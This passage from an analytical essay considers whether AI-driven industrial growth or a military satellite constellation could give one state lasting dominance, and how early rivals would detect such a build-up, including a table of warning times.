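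The podcast with MacAskill raises the possibility that having twice a rival's output could amount to 30 years of technological advantage, enough for military dominance. Countries have recently taken about 30 years to double their output, while their technology improved a great deal. But in Binder's industrial explosion, output doubles without any new technology. A country could have twice as many factories as its rival and build the same satellites. It would gain a technological lead only if it also did more research and got the results through testing.

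Space may offer another way to turn a temporary lead into a permanent one. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that seized most of the rest could become far richer than any other. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take more than 60 per cent of those resources. It is also unclear whether a country with a head start in low orbit could keep rivals out. A communications constellation would not stop a rival from launching its own, but a working fleet of space-based interceptors might be able to shoot down the rival's rockets.

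### How much warning rivals would get

Davidson leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader, and the critic assumes they wouldn't. Whether they would may be the most important question for a military constellation. A rival doesn't have to match 2,000 satellites if it can threaten them, and it would have the best chance of doing that while the constellation was small.

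The table uses the earlier case of a three-year lead time and yearly doubling, in which the state finishes after 6.4 years. Each date on which the rival notices is an assumption.

| What the rival notices | Years after the decision | Years left until the 2,000th satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Funding or contracts | 0.5 | 5.9 |
| New factories | 1.5 | 4.9 |
| First production launches | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| 500 satellites in orbit | 4.7 | 1.6 |

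If a rival has the same industry and starts its own constellation as soon as it notices the first one, it finishes later by however long it took to notice. A state that hid its programme until the first launch would therefore gain a three-year head start, much more than it would get from having better AI for six months. Halving the lead time before the first launch would cut that head start to a year and a half, but would also give the rival less time to prepare other responses.

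Keeping the secret would be hard in the United States, where SDA publishes its schedule and Congress debates the budget. A more secretive state could hide its contracts, and perhaps the purpose of a factory, but not the launches. Missile-warning satellites detect rockets, and private observers already count Starlink satellites in orbit.

An industrial explosion would be even more visible. If plants ran around the clock, Binder's 20 million robots in the fourth year would grow to hundreds of millions by the eighth. The factories, mines and power stations needed to support them would be too large to hide. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect a fairly gradual start, because people would have to help build the first capable robots.

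Economic statistics might give less notice. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 signs of explosive growth, updated monthly, and has found no decisive evidence of it so far. These indicators could show explosive growth across a whole economy, but a satellite programme costing less than a tenth of one year's defence budget would barely affect them.

Seeing a build-up is also easier than knowing what it is for. A factory that makes internet satellites could switch to military ones built on the same bus, and a rival might not be sure until it detected unusual sensors or signals. It might treat a harmless commercial network as a threat, or respond too late to a real one. Binder's interview with Moorhouse covers why competition makes restraint unstable, and this uncertainty would make it even less stable. A government that couldn't tell whether its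 rival had begun a military build-up would have a reason to start its own now, given the three years of lead time.
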